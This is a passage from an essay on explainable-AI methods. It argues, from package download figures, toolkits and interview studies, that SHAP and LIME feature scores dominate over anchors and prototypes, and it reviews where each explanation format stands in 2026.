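A lack of software doesn't explain the preference for feature scores either. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a free toolkit that IBM created in 2019 with ten explanation methods, including ProtoDash, which chooses weighted prototypes. The independent LF AI & Data Foundation later adopted the toolkit. Seldon's Alibi offered anchors at around the same time. Few people have used prototypes or anchors since then, although anyone able to install a Python package could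 do so.

The download figures allow a more exact comparison. The packages lime and anchor-exp come from the same developer and have the same permissive licence. Both were last updated in 2020, lime in June and anchor-exp in September. People nevertheless download lime about 500 times as often. Differences in reputation, licence or maintenance can't explain that. (Alibi's licence is more restrictive, which may discourage some companies from using its version of anchors.)

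This leaves two main possible reasons, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed. One is that a uniform list of numbers has practical advantages. The other is that once SHAP and LIME were well known, tutorials taught them, reviewers expected them and other software included them, which made them more popular still. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) presents a library for businesses built around LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, without rules or prototypes among its main techniques. IBM's toolkit also lists shap and lime among the packages it can install, so even people who came for prototypes could end up with feature scores.

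The number of packages that depend on shap and the interviews both provide some evidence for the second candidate. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, and that it sometimes became a formality. A team in that position has little reason to look beyond the best-known tool. But nobody has measured how much of SHAP's popularity comes from its merits and how much from habit. That would require something like comparing similar companies whose software offered different explanations by default.

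### Where the formats stand in 2026

SHAP's lead is probably still growing. The *shap* package had 7.5 million downloads a month in May 2025, according to ClickHouse, and about 14 million a month in spring 2026, based on DepScope's weekly figure, although the two sites may count differently. Its developers were still releasing new versions in March 2026.

Anchors are now mainly a research topic. The inventors' package has not changed since 2020, and the latest stable release of Seldon's library, *alibi*, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels. Work on the method continues, for example with MAnchors in 2026. Rules are used more steadily in proofs about small models.

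Prototypes are still used in medicine and image recognition, where an expert can learn from a picture of a similar case. Surveys of networks with built-in prototypes still appear, but IBM's toolkit has fewer than 400 downloads a week. Prototypes may be more common in practice than this suggests, because a company can show its staff the three most similar past cases with an ordinary database search, which would not appear in the download counts of explanation packages.

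The use of influential training examples has changed the most, because the main users are no longer the people Koh and Liang's critics had in mind, such as loan applicants and insurance customers. Developers of language models and robots now use training data attribution to decide which data to keep, weight or collect. They already have the model and the data, and their large amounts of computing power make the calculations less of an obstacle. Privacy also matters less, because the examples stay with people who already hold them. For the public, the nearest equivalent is a text search such as OLMoTrace.

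In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked what users want from these methods. They interviewed ten people who work with AI and collected 31 survey responses. They found tasks that attribution researchers had largely overlooked, and they argue that the field should start from users' needs instead of competing over mathematical accuracy. The samples are too small to show how common any one need is. But the insurer's experience supports their argument, because more accurate influence estimates would still not have given its customers the similar drivers it had hoped to show them.
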